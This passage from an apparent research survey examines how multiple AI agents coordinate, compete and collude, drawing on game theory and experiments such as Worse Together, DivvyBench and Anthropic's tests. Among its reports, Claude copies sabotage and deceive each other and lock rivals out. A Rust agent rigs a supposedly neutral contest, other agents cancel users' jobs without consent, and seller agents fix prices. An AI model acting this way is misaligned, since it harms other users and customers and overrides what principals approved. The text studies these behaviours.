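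Sourbut and colleagues divide each kind of failure into a problem of alignment and a problem of capability, which gives four measures:

- **Individual alignment** is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's, from 0 (opposite) to 1 (identical).
- **Individual capability** is how close an agent comes to its best reply, given what the others do.
- **Collective alignment** is how closely the agents' preferences match those of an imaginary agent that pursues the welfare of the whole group.
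- **Collective capability** is how far the group gets from its worst equilibrium towards its best possible outcome.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of these can take any value while the other three stay fixed, and that principals can lose almost everything even with perfect control over their agents. Suppose two perfectly faithful agents each get 1 if both cooperate, 0.01 if both defect, 1.01 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Both defect, and their principals lose 99 percent of what they could have had.

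In simulations of random games with about ten outcomes each, the principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures when the other three were held at 0.9. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the paper attributes to how easy it is to coordinate in small games.

### Nearly equal payoffs and the worst outcome

Agents with almost the same goal can do much worse than agents with exactly the same goal. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example in which two agents each provide one part of a service and choose that part's quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a small private bonus. The bonus is 4 for the agent that chose the lower quality and 0 for the agent that chose the higher, or 2 each if they chose the same.

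| Quality both choose | Payoff to each | Payoff to an agent that drops one level |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | – |

When both agents choose the same quality level above 0, either can gain 1 by going one level lower. If they choose different levels, the agent with the higher one gains by matching or undercutting the other. If both choose 0, the worst possible service, neither can gain by changing its choice, and this is the only such pair. This is a form of the traveller's dilemma, the price game that language models played uncooperatively in *CoopEval* when they had no contract or mediator.

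The two agents' payoffs never differ by more than 4. If qualities ranged from 0 to 1,000, that difference would be tiny compared with the part of the payoff they share, yet both choosing 0 would still be the only equilibrium. This depends on the size of the bonus relative to one step in quality. If the bonus for the lower choice were 1 instead of 4, with 0.5 each for a tie, an agent would no longer gain by undercutting the other. Every pair of equal choices would then be an equilibrium, and the agents would face a coordination problem instead of a social dilemma.

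Concern for the other agent also helps, but agents need more of it than in the pool. Dropping quality from 7 to 6 raises an agent's payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 3, so the top quality is stable only if each agent values its partner's payoff at least a third as much as its own. If the agents could adjust quality in tenths, they would need to value it about 0.9 times as much.

Conitzer and Oesterheld interpret the game in two ways. Both agents may be almost perfectly aligned with humanity as a whole, or each may be perfectly aligned with a different group of people, with slight conflicts between the groups' objectives. The second interpretation describes agents with different owners who want nearly the same thing. The result assumes that each agent expects the other to keep undercutting, so agents that interact repeatedly could reach a better outcome.

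### Agreeing to cooperate, but on different terms

In the prisoner's dilemma there is little doubt about what cooperation means. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, study games in which several outcomes could count as cooperative and the players prefer different ones. Their main example is a version of the game "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two players want to attend the same concert:

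| | Other chooses Bach | Other chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Choose Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the players meet many times and both want a fair arrangement. If fairness means the highest total, they should always choose Bach, for a total of 5. If it means the most equal result, they should always choose Stravinsky. If it means the highest product of the two payoffs, John Nash's criterion for bargaining, they should split their evenings equally between the two, for average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Reasonable people defend all three standards, and players who follow different ones can end up at different concerts every time.

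Stastny and colleagues trained agents for a 100-round version. Each agent learned a cooperative strategy that served a chosen standard, and a punishment for partners that departed from it. They then paired agents from separate training runs. The figures are average payoffs per round:

| Standards the agents learned | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both learned to seek the highest total | 3.87 | 0.97 |
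| Both learned to avoid inequality | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One learned each standard | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both agents in the last row were cooperative by their own standard, but they got nothing. Tests on the prisoner's dilemma can't reveal this weakness, because every standard under consideration recommends mutual cooperation in that game. An agent that has passed many such tests may still fail with a partner whose developer had a different idea of fairness.

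Letting agents talk first only partly solves the problem. Stastny and colleagues consider a rule under which each agent announces which standards it will accept, and a random draw picks one that both accept. If both accept either standard, they average 3 and 1.5. But if Player 2 accepts either, Player 1 can get 4 by accepting only the highest total, which leaves Player 2 with 1. If Player 1 accepts either, Player 2 can get 2 by accepting only equality. If both insist, both get 0. Owners whose interests differ therefore have a reason to make their agents insist on one standard, even if everyone wants an agreement. In the format task, by contrast, an agent never does worse by announcing that it accepts either format.

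The owners could agree on a standard before they deploy their agents. Stastny and colleagues think full agreement is easy in small games but probably impractical for complex systems, so they call for methods that need only limited agreement.

### One agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured what happens when people who share a resource each send their own agent. They point out that this is already possible outside the laboratory, since several people's agents can add dishes to one group order through DoorDash, a food delivery service. Their experiment has 77 scenarios in four environments:

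- 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens that is too small for all their computing jobs.
- Four programmers want to merge their code before a release deadline, but there isn't time to test it all.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, which means moving someone with a routine appointment.
- Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people place one food order or make one booking, and one of them has a special request.

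In each scenario, they compared a single agent that served everyone (the coordinator) with a team in which each user had their own agent. The teams ran both with and without a way to send messages. No agent in a team had a built-in group goal. These are the results for the first three environments, as percentages of the best possible score or, for the clinic, of urgent patients booked on time without leaving the displaced patient unbooked:

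| Environment | Opus 5, team with messages | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team with messages | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Code release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |

In the fourth environment, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the team. Without messages, teams fell to 7 and 2 percent on the token budget and rarely honoured the special request. On the clinic episodes that both kinds of team ran, however, Opus 5 agents scored higher without direct messages (81.0 percent) than with them (69.5 percent), though they could still coordinate through shared patient notes.

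Some of the teams' behaviour looks like conflict. On the token budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 agents never did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than others of the same scenario, so overriding another user sometimes helped the group.

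Much of the shortfall came from inaction and deference rather than selfishness. As teams on the token budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. An agent that does nothing isn't serving its own user either. At the clinic, agents were often too deferential. When callers gave all the facts at once, 53 percent of the urgent patients that Sonnet 5 teams failed to book were offered something else, such as a place on a waiting list. Opus 5 agents tended to book a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. A patient's agent that pushed harder for its own patient would have done better in both cases.

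Group orders failed largely because of timing. In at least 94 percent of completed team episodes, the special request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of them. Agents honoured the request much more often when they had it in view.

### A team leader as a remedy

Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams on the token budget a leader, an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to create the most value for the group. In some versions only the leader could change jobs, while in others it could only give advice. Every version beat the leaderless team at every size. When the leader was also told to rank jobs by value, the teams beat the coordinator in groups of 4 and 8, but not in groups of 16.

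Leaders that could only advise succeeded even though advice doesn't change anyone's payoff. An agent that counted only its user's jobs would ignore a request to give up tokens it could use. The agents may have given some weight to other users, or they may have had little to lose. A job that runs out of budget before it finishes earns nothing, so withdrawing it early leaves its user no worse off.

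In the code release, a leader that announced the order of priority and dropped the last item raised both models' teams to 97 percent. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader once they knew the order. Their problem was therefore largely that they lacked shared priorities, which the ordinary teams had mostly failed to work out. On group orders, letting only a leader check out worked no better than rerunning the failed episodes. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73.1 percent of failed Opus 5 episodes, compared with 45.5 percent for a plain rerun.

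At the clinic, agents did better when they were also told to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from any caller, and book before ending the call. Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent and Sonnet 5 teams from 65.3 to 91.8 percent. Both teams then beat their coordinators, but the coordinators had not received the same instructions, so this doesn't show that separate agents are better.

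In the main comparison between teams and coordinators, a coordinator has everyone's requests in one context and is responsible for everyone, whereas each agent in a team has only part of the information and serves one user. Because the comparison changes both things at once, *Worse Together* is strong evidence that one agent per user can be worse for the group, but weaker evidence that conflicting goals are the reason. A coordinator also doesn't make the users agree. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent that serves several people has to deal with their conflicting objectives and private information itself.

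The researchers are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench, which covers every environment except the code release. Running each scenario once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens, so few groups will be able to repeat the work at full scale.

### Three copies with incompatible tasks

Anthropic tested a much sharper conflict, modelled on behaviour it had seen in real use. In each run, it started three copies of one Claude model on a shared server and told each to convert the same Python program into a different programming language. At first, the copies didn't know about each other. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran the test 120 times for each model.

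With every model, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own, sometimes by deception. Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups. A run ended by force if one copy shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed on a way to stop. The fourth group was made up of runs that never settled.

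The endings depended heavily on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly reached an ending within two hours, and 98 percent of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many successful runs, the copies recognised that they had conflicting instructions, cleaned up the damage and asked a human to intervene. But Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked the other copies out before making peace. Anthropic concludes that a model's skill at carrying out tasks doesn't make it better at coordinating.

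The game the copies were in depends on how they read their instructions. If a copy takes "convert this program to Rust" literally, it gains nothing when the program ends up in another language, so it has no reason to prefer a rival's success to an endless fight. But the person who wrote the instruction presumably also wants a working server. A copy that takes this into account will prefer any stable outcome to the fight, though it will still rank its own language first. Its game is then much like Bach or Stravinsky, and a truce makes sense.

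In several runs, Mythos 5 copies chose a language by holding a contest to see which ran fastest. The Rust copy looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the losers abandoned their own users' instructions. In delegation-game terms, the group's cooperation improved, but whether control failed depends on what those users wanted. A user who cared only about getting the server running might be content. A user who had good reason to need another language would be worse off because of a deal they never approved.

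### Cooperation at the customer's expense

Agents from different owners can also cooperate too well. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. In a single round of such a game, sellers have a strong reason to undercut each other. If three sellers buy at 10, sell at 20 and share 90 customers equally, each makes a profit of 300. A seller that cuts its price to 19 and attracts every customer makes 810. If all the sellers keep undercutting each other, the price falls towards 10, which is bad for them and good for their customers.

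When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Because the game had several rounds, a seller had reason to expect that others would answer a price cut with their own, and that expectation was enough for the agents to cooperate without a common goal.

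Each agent served its owner's profits, at least in the narrow sense, and no agent represented the customers. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that people generally want firms to compete on price, so researchers who study cooperation may sometimes need to learn how to prevent it. Giving agents a common goal doesn't protect outsiders either. Anthropic found that in simulated consultancies and software teams whose agents shared a goal, groups reached more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents did.

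### Instructions or dispositions

Instructions can create conflict between copies of a model that would otherwise work together. Claude agents that shared a prompt reviewed one another's findings while searching for software flaws, but Claude agents with incompatible prompts sabotaged each other. Copies of Kimi K2 also wrote different strategies for the prisoner's dilemma when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave them different aims.

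Different models can also behave very differently under the same instructions. All the models in the migration test received incompatible tasks, but only some usually reached a truce. Opus 5 never stopped another user's job without consent, while the GPT and Qwen agents did so several times per episode. Incompatible instructions make conflict possible, and the model's dispositions strongly influence how far it escalates.

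A market experiment suggests that an owner's preferred bargaining style matters less than the choice of model. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports on a week in December 2025 when Claude agents traded goods for 69 Anthropic employees. Some employees asked for friendly negotiation and others for hard bargaining, but these instructions barely affected the results. Sellers represented by Opus 4.5 instead of the smaller Haiku 4.5 got $2.68 more per item on average, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. All the agents had instructions to trade for their own user, so the experiment compares negotiating styles rather than goals.

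Researchers could settle the question by measuring how much an agent will give up for another agent's user. They could offer it choices in which its own user loses 1 and another user gains more, raising the gain until the agent accepts. An agent that first accepts at 5 gives the other user a weight of about one fifth. That would be enough for it to contribute to the pool, where the threshold is one eleventh, but not to maintain the quality of the two-part service, where the threshold is one third.

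The test would need to cover several models and at least three instructions: serve only your user, serve all users equally, and an ordinary request that doesn't mention other users. If the weight changed with the instruction and hardly differed between models, owners would largely determine which game their agents play. If each model kept roughly the same weight whatever its instructions, developers would largely determine it. Every agent should also have the same information in all versions of the test, so that researchers don't mistake ignorance of another user's needs for indifference. Sourbut and colleagues add that researchers must observe agents both alone and together to distinguish poor individual skill from poor cooperation.

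A single round of testing might still overstate how much agents will cooperate in actual use. An owner whose agent keeps conceding has a reason to rewrite its prompt or switch to another model, so the researchers would have to let owners see the results and change their agents, then run the test again.

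## Whether identical agents can divide work

Even if their owners' interests coincide, agents still have to coordinate, and being identical helps with some tasks and hinders others. Copies of one model that have the same prompt and make no random choices would all pick the same option in the format task, so they would succeed without communicating. But if 100 such copies had 100 files to check, they would all open the same one.

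### The limit on separating by chance

Identical agents can pick different tasks if they choose at random, but Yuan and colleagues prove a limit on how often this works. Suppose N agents choose among K tasks simultaneously and without communicating, each drawing independently from the same probability distribution.

1. Suppose first that every task is equally likely. The first agent can take any task. The second avoids that task with probability 1 − 1/K, the third avoids the first two with probability 1 − 2/K, and so on up to the last agent, which has N − 1 tasks to avoid.
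2. The chance that all N agents pick different tasks is therefore (1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K).
3. No other distribution does better. Take two tasks with probabilities a and b, and keep their sum fixed. The chance of avoiding a clash then depends only on the product ab, and never falls as ab rises. The product is largest when a and b are equal, so making the tasks equally likely gives the best chance.

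| Agents | Tasks | Highest chance that all pick different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 100 | about 10⁻⁴² |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.61 |

This is the calculation behind the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not. To keep the chance of a clash steady, the number of tasks has to grow roughly with the square of the number of agents. This limit holds for every model, prompt and sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's choices are), as long as all the agents draw from one distribution. Agents that need to choose the same task face no such limit, because the distribution can put all its probability on one task.

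The limit matters most when a single clash makes the whole job fail. If checking each file is useful on its own, 100 agents that choose at random check about 63 of the 100 files in the first round. If they then choose at random among the unchecked files, only about two are left after the second round. The two rounds take 200 checks where 100 would have been enough, which may be acceptable if checks are quick.

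### What a shared policy guarantees

Developers often train one policy and run it on every agent, so it matters whether a single agent could do better by switching to a different policy. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two identical self-driving taxis. One group of people needs to go home and another needs to go to work. Both taxis receive a payoff of 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one.

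If both taxis choose "home" with probability p, the average payoff is 1 + 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 1.5 when each tosses a fair coin. Splitting up for certain would yield 2, but neither taxi can achieve this alone, because as long as one tosses a coin, the average is 1.5 whatever the other does.

McLennan (1998) reached a related result earlier, in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, for elections in which all voters want the same outcome but have different information. If honest voting leads to good decisions, some equilibrium does too, and in symmetric situations that equilibrium can be one in which all voters use the same strategy.

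Emmons and colleagues prove a more general theorem for common-payoff games. Call a shared policy locally optimal if no small change, made to every agent's copy at once, raises the payoff. Any such policy is an equilibrium, so no single agent can gain even by a large change. The proof runs as follows for agents in interchangeable positions:

1. Suppose one agent could raise the payoff by switching to some action while the others kept the shared policy.
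2. Now change every copy of the policy slightly, moving a tiny probability ε to that action. The chance that this alters exactly one agent's action is roughly proportional to ε. The chance that it alters two or more is roughly proportional to ε², which is far smaller.
3. When it alters exactly one agent's action, the average effect is the gain from step 1. If ε is small enough, that gain outweighs anything that happens when several agents change together.
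4. The small change to all the copies therefore raises the payoff, so the policy wasn't locally optimal.

The theorem is useful because training methods usually search by small steps and aren't guaranteed to find the best policy overall. If training reaches a local optimum, a developer can't then improve the result without changing at least two copies. If payoffs are only nearly equal, or the policy is only close to a local optimum, an agent that deviates can gain only a little. But a developer may be unable to tell how close the policy is to a local optimum.

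Two agents can sometimes gain by changing together in opposite directions. If one taxi goes home 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, they split up slightly more often and the average rises from 1.5 to 1.52. Emmons and colleagues show that, apart from certain degenerate games, small changes like these can produce a gain exactly when the shared policy involves random choice. In the random common-payoff games they generated, with two to five players, the best shared policy they found was random in 36 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the size of the game. In those cases, agents that learned to differ could have done better.

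Identical agents don't always benefit from trying to choose different actions. In another example, ten robots earn 1 if all choose action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and 0 otherwise. If each robot chose b one time in ten and c the rest of the time, exactly one would choose b in only 39 percent of attempts. Splitting between b and c would have to earn about 2.6 times as much as all choosing a before it was worth trying.

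*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) considers what happens if each agent also knows that its partner is similar. In its model, an agent expects that any change to its own strategy will, with some probability, also appear in its partner's. In two-player common-payoff games with interchangeable positions, the best shared policy remains an equilibrium whatever that probability is. Similarity might support superrational cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't settle which of two taxis should drive home.

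### Leaders in anonymous networks

Messages don't solve this problem for agents that are identical in every respect. Computer scientists have studied the question as leader election, in which a network of processors must agree on exactly one of its members. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) credits the central result to Dana Angluin, who showed in 1980 that no deterministic procedure can elect a leader in an anonymous network, where processors have no names. Fokkink, in *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks*, sets out the argument for processors that form a ring and run the same program:

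1. At the start, all the processors are in the same state, and all the channels between them carry the same messages.
2. If one processor can take a step, so can every other. If all of them take it, they are again in the same state and the channels again carry the same messages.
3. The processors can therefore go on indefinitely without any difference arising. If one of them declared itself leader, all the others would do so too.

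Two identical agents that negotiate over a file can get stuck in the same way. Each offers the file to the other, each accepts, and both open it.

*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) describes two ways for otherwise identical processors to choose a leader. They can be given different identities and a rule such as "the smallest number wins", or they can toss coins until their results differ, which will happen sooner or later. Coin tosses can't guarantee a leader by any fixed deadline, because everyone's tosses might match until then. A lopsided network can also distinguish the processors. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* considers a network with two groups of processors, in which each processor is linked to every processor in the other group and to none in its own. The processors can elect a leader exactly when the sizes of the two groups have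 no common factor greater than 1, so groups of 2 and 3 can elect one but groups of 2 and 4 can't.

Random identifiers combine the two remedies. Each of the 100 agents draws a number from one to a million and posts it where the others can read it. The agent with the smallest number takes the first file, the next takes the second, and so on. The collision limit still applies, but the developer can make the range as large as needed. With a million numbers, all 100 agents draw different ones about 99.5 percent of the time. The agents have to post their numbers because each needs to see the others' to know its place in the order.

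### DivvyBench

Yuan and colleagues built a test called DivvyBench for agents that can't post anything. Two agents see the same eight targets and have ten steps to take them all. At each step, both choose a target at the same moment, without messages. There are two kinds of target:

- A Competitive target counts only if exactly one agent chooses it. If both do, they collide and the step is wasted.
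- A Cooperative target counts only if both agents choose it in the same step.

The team succeeds or fails together, so "competitive" describes the target and not the agents' motives. Each episode contains either eight targets of one kind or four of each. The targets are coloured balls on a table, areas for drones to survey, or places in a flat for robots to search. The researchers ran 150 episodes per setting. Both agents used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with extended reasoning turned off, and their prompts differed only in a line that called one agent the leader and the other the follower.

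They compared seven ways of instructing the agents to reason. The figures are the percentages of episodes in which the team took every target in time.

| Instruction | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 41 | 97 | 57 |
| Take the option that stands out | 47 | 42 | 50 |
| Avoid plans that rest on a reversible convention | 57 | 67 | 36 |
| Predict the partner's action and respond to it | 73 | 87 | 54 |
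| Infer the partner's intention and complement it | 69 | 72 | 35 |
| Test hypotheses about the partner's strategy | 66 | 62 | 47 |
| Theory of Scene | 99 | 100 | 99 |

The Competitive scores are worse than they look, because one agent working alone could take all eight targets in eight steps. The rules of the game imply that even two agents picking at random among the remaining targets would finish within the ten-step limit about 98 percent of the time. The agents failed because they kept favouring the same targets, even after a collision. Random choice would almost never work in the Cooperative setting, where the agents have to match their choices eight times.

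The Theory of Scene method's success rate in the Competitive setting is barely above what random choice would achieve, though it wasted only 15 percent of steps, compared with roughly a quarter. Its main advantage is that one set of instructions handled both kinds of target.

### Why predicting a copy fails

Three of the methods in the table rely on what psychologists call "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe and intend. This can fail when the agents are identical and can't talk. If the red ball stands out to both agents, each predicts that its partner will take red, so both take blue and collide. If both foresee this and switch to green, they collide on green. Thinking further ahead doesn't help, because the partner is thinking equally far ahead.

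The accuracy of the predictions fits this account. Agents that predicted their partner's action were right about 91 percent of the time in the Cooperative setting but only about 30 percent in the Competitive one. Their accuracy didn't improve after the first step, even though they could then see their partner's earlier actions. Predictions were therefore most reliable in the setting where agents told simply to take the most useful action already did well.

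Prediction also hurts agents that need to meet. When several targets stand out equally, each agent picks one partly at random and expects its partner to do the same. In the Cooperative setting, the simplest instruction scored 97 percent, while the three methods based on prediction scored between 62 and 87 percent.

### A label and a rule

Before acting, an agent using the Theory of Scene method determines whether the agents' responsibilities overlap or someone has already divided the work. It also determines whether each target needs all the agents at once, only one agent, or several agents in sequence. The agent then puts the targets in an order that its partner could also work out. If the targets need all the agents, both agents take the first one on the list. If the targets need one agent each, the agents split the list according to their roles.

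Yuan and colleagues kept these instructions fixed and varied only the labels that distinguished the agents. At temperature 0, where the model makes almost no random choices, the success rates were:

| Labels | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 100 | 8.0 |
| "A0" and "A1" | 92.7 | 100 | 99.3 |
| "Leader" and "Follower" | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Without labels, the agents met every time and almost never separated, as one would expect from Angluin's result. Raising the temperature to 1.0 increased the Competitive score to only 11.3 percent.

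Labels were not enough on their own either. In the version with coloured balls, agents that were called leader and follower but had no instructions for dividing the work completed no Competitive episodes at temperature 0. The label "leader" doesn't specify which ball to take. Agents need both a public difference and a rule that turns it into a division of labour. When the researchers supplied both, the agents were very good at recognising which part of the rule applied and carrying it out, but the experiment doesn't show that copies would invent such a rule themselves.

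The researchers also gave the two questions to agents that still chose their action by predicting their partner's behavior. These agents improved from 73 to 89 percent in the Competitive setting but fell from 87 to 69 percent in the Cooperative one. The right information therefore wasn't enough when agents still based their final choice on a prediction.

The Theory of Scene method still scored close to perfect with three other models and with teams of up to five agents. The other methods' scores varied a lot between models. GPT-OSS-20B, told only to take the most useful action, finished 93 percent of Competitive episodes. All four models were fairly small, and the main experiments switched off extended reasoning, so the low scores may not apply to the strongest current systems.

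### A pool that regrows

Yuan and colleagues also used GovSim, an existing simulation in which five agents share a resource such as a lake of fish. The pool holds up to 100 units. In each of 12 rounds, every agent privately decides how many units to take, and whatever is left then doubles, up to that limit. If the pool falls below 5 units, it collapses and the game ends. Starting from a full pool, the group can take 50 units a round, or 10 per agent, indefinitely. The original simulation lets agents talk between rounds, but the researchers removed these conversations.

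Pools lasted for 85 percent of the 12 rounds on average with the Theory of Scene method, 59 percent when agents avoided reversible conventions, and 32 percent when they predicted one another's actions. An agent that predicted others would take a lot had a reason to take a lot first. The Theory of Scene groups harvested 400 units on average, compared with the 650 a group could have harvested by taking 50 units a round and emptying the pool at the end.

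Each agent in GovSim was instructed to maximise its own harvest, so GovSim is not a common-payoff game. An agent that takes 20 units instead of 10 gains at the others' expense, at least at first. The Theory of Scene instructions to divide a contested resource therefore also worked as a norm of restraint. The GovSim results don't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the pool correctly and how much came from greater willingness to share.

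The researchers then raised the number of agents from 5 to 100 without enlarging the pool. With every method except Theory of Scene, groups had almost entirely failed at 50 agents. Some agents asked for half the pool, which is the right amount for a single harvester but uses up the whole group's allowance. With Theory of Scene, survival stayed constant up to 20 agents in two of the three scenarios, and groups of 50 sustained the resource for more than half of the rounds.

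With 100 agents, a fair share is half a unit, but agents can take only whole units. The pool lasts only if about half of them take one unit and the rest take nothing, so the agents need to break symmetry, not just show restraint. If each agent tossed a coin to decide, the harvest would average 50 units but would often be off by five or so, and the agents would have to lower their odds of taking a unit after a harvest that was too large.

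Agents that predicted one another also had trouble in large groups. Those that tested hypotheses about their partners described an average of 92 of the other 99, and 48 percent of their decisions were lost because their answers were too long or unreadable. The Theory of Scene method avoids this problem because an agent needs to know only how many others there are.

Even so, the method did not reliably prevent collapse in longer games. In games of 120 rounds, half of the pools in one scenario had collapsed by round 12, and half in another by round 28. The collapse typically happened in a single round, when agents divided the whole pool among themselves instead of the half they could safely take. If one of five agents makes this mistake with a full pool, 40 units remain and the pool recovers to 80, but if all five make it in the same round, nothing remains.

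### Conformity among Claude agents

Anthropic saw agents make the same choices in much more open-ended tasks. When 30 agents running on the same model came online together to build a game, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". At least 35 percent of all pairs of agents therefore chose matching names, although the number of possible names is practically unlimited. Agents choosing at random from a list of equally likely names would match that often only if the list had no more than three names.

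In another experiment, several agents with no guidance on what to write about gave their first short story the same title. When a swarm had to create something impressive, over half of the agents built either ray tracers, which produce realistic images, or compilers that can compile their own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate. Evidently, agents that can communicate won't necessarily use that ability to choose different projects.

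Conformity was more harmful when agents shared a limited resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system that could handle only limited traffic. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Similar reasoning may explain why so many agents chose the same tactic, but they also had an incentive to choose it. Sending more requests may improve an agent's own chances while slowing everyone down, so dissimilar agents might also have flooded the system. A limit on requests would address this problem, but giving the agents different names would not.

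Even though they could talk, agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma also settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. They chose alike, as the argument from similarity assumes, but this did not lead them to cooperate.

### The crowded bar

The El Farol problem, named after a bar, is similar. Each person wants to go to the bar, but only if it isn't too crowded. If everyone expects it to be empty, everyone goes and it is full. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) treat the bar as a shared resource such as electricity or computing power. They tested groups of three or four agents, with room for one or two. Each of the 43 runs lasted 30 to 100 rounds. In each round, the agents chose simultaneously whether to go, without communicating. They knew the capacity and the recent attendance. An agent gained a point for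 going when there was room or for staying away when the bar was overcrowded. Otherwise it lost a point.

Larger models overcrowded the bar in 72.5 percent of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8 percent, though Mori and Johnson caution that other conditions also differed between these runs. They calculate that if each agent went with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents, three agents with one place would overcrowd the bar 25.9 percent of the time, and four agents with two places 31.25 percent. They attribute the higher rates among the models to the agents reasoning alike, since agents that draw the same conclusion from the same attendance record tend to go at the same time.

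The coin-toss comparison leaves too much of the overcrowding to be explained by the agents' similarity. Under the scoring rule, an agent that goes out with that low probability could gain by going more often. If agents choose independently and none can gain by changing its odds, three agents competing for one place would each go half the time and overcrowd the bar in 50 percent of rounds, while four agents competing for two places would overcrowd it in about 57 percent. The smaller models' 53.8 percent is therefore about what independent, self-interested agents would produce in these two set-ups. The larger models' 72.5 percent is harder to explain this way, but the overcrowding rate alone doesn't distinguish correlated choices from a general tendency to go.

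The models were also older, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers prompted the agents with different personalities, such as cautious, contrarian or optimistic, so they were not strict copies. These differences did not keep the groups within capacity.

### How far different contexts would help

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

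DivvyBench's results suggest which differences between agents matter. When one agent saw the list of targets in reverse order, the scores of teams told to take the most useful action rose from 41 to 95 percent in the Competitive setting but fell from 97 percent to 0 in the Cooperative one. Giving one agent a different model, Gemma-4-26B, raised the Competitive score only to 53 percent. A difference in how the agents reasoned helped most. One agent took the most useful action while the other predicted what its partner would do, which worked because the partner wasn't also predicting. These pairs finished 97 percent of Competitive episodes, 89 percent of Cooperative ones and 81 percent of Mixed ones.

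A difference in context therefore helps agents divide work only if it affects their choices, and the same difference can also stop them from meeting when they need to. Yuan and colleagues show that if two agents' probabilities across targets overlap by half, the agents will choose the same target at most half the time, even if both are trying to meet.

The reversed lists worked so well partly because the researchers had arranged for the two agents to see different targets first. In ordinary use, nobody arranges the agents' contexts. Suppose each agent's context is an independent draw from the same population of users, and no agent can see another's. Before the contexts are known, each agent's choice is then an independent draw from the same distribution, so the collision limit applies again. Ten such agents with ten tasks will all pick different tasks at most 4 times in 10,000, no matter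 how varied their users are. Differences that other agents can't see can keep most of the agents from choosing the same task, but reliably giving each agent its own task requires differences that the others can see or that someone has arranged.

Differences between agents' contexts may also disappear when the agents most need them. If a popular cloud service fails, every affected agent reads the same error message and has to decide when to retry. The part of the context that matters for this decision is nearly identical across agents, even if their users have nothing in common.

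A researcher could measure this by collecting a few hundred realistic contexts, interrupting each with the same choice among 20 equally good servers, and running each context many times. The researcher would then compare how often two runs of the same context produce the same choice with how often two runs of different contexts do. If both rates were high and similar, differences in context would barely separate the agents. If the first rate were high and the second close to 5 percent, the lowest possible for 20 servers, contexts would separate the agents about as well as private differences can.

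The test should also include a version in which all the agents must choose the same server, to measure how variety affects their ability to do so, and one in which each agent has a public number. Without numbers, even the best result would leave many clashes. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, and at a match rate of 5 percent, nine or ten pairs would choose the same server.

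## How the number of agents changes the problem

N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a group ten times as large has about a hundred times as many pairs that could clash or need to talk. Most experiments on language models have used ten agents or fewer, but OpenAI's mathematics swarm already had about 10,000. Results from small groups may not carry over to large ones, because some tasks become nearly impossible for purely mathematical reasons as the group grows, and agents may also behave differently.

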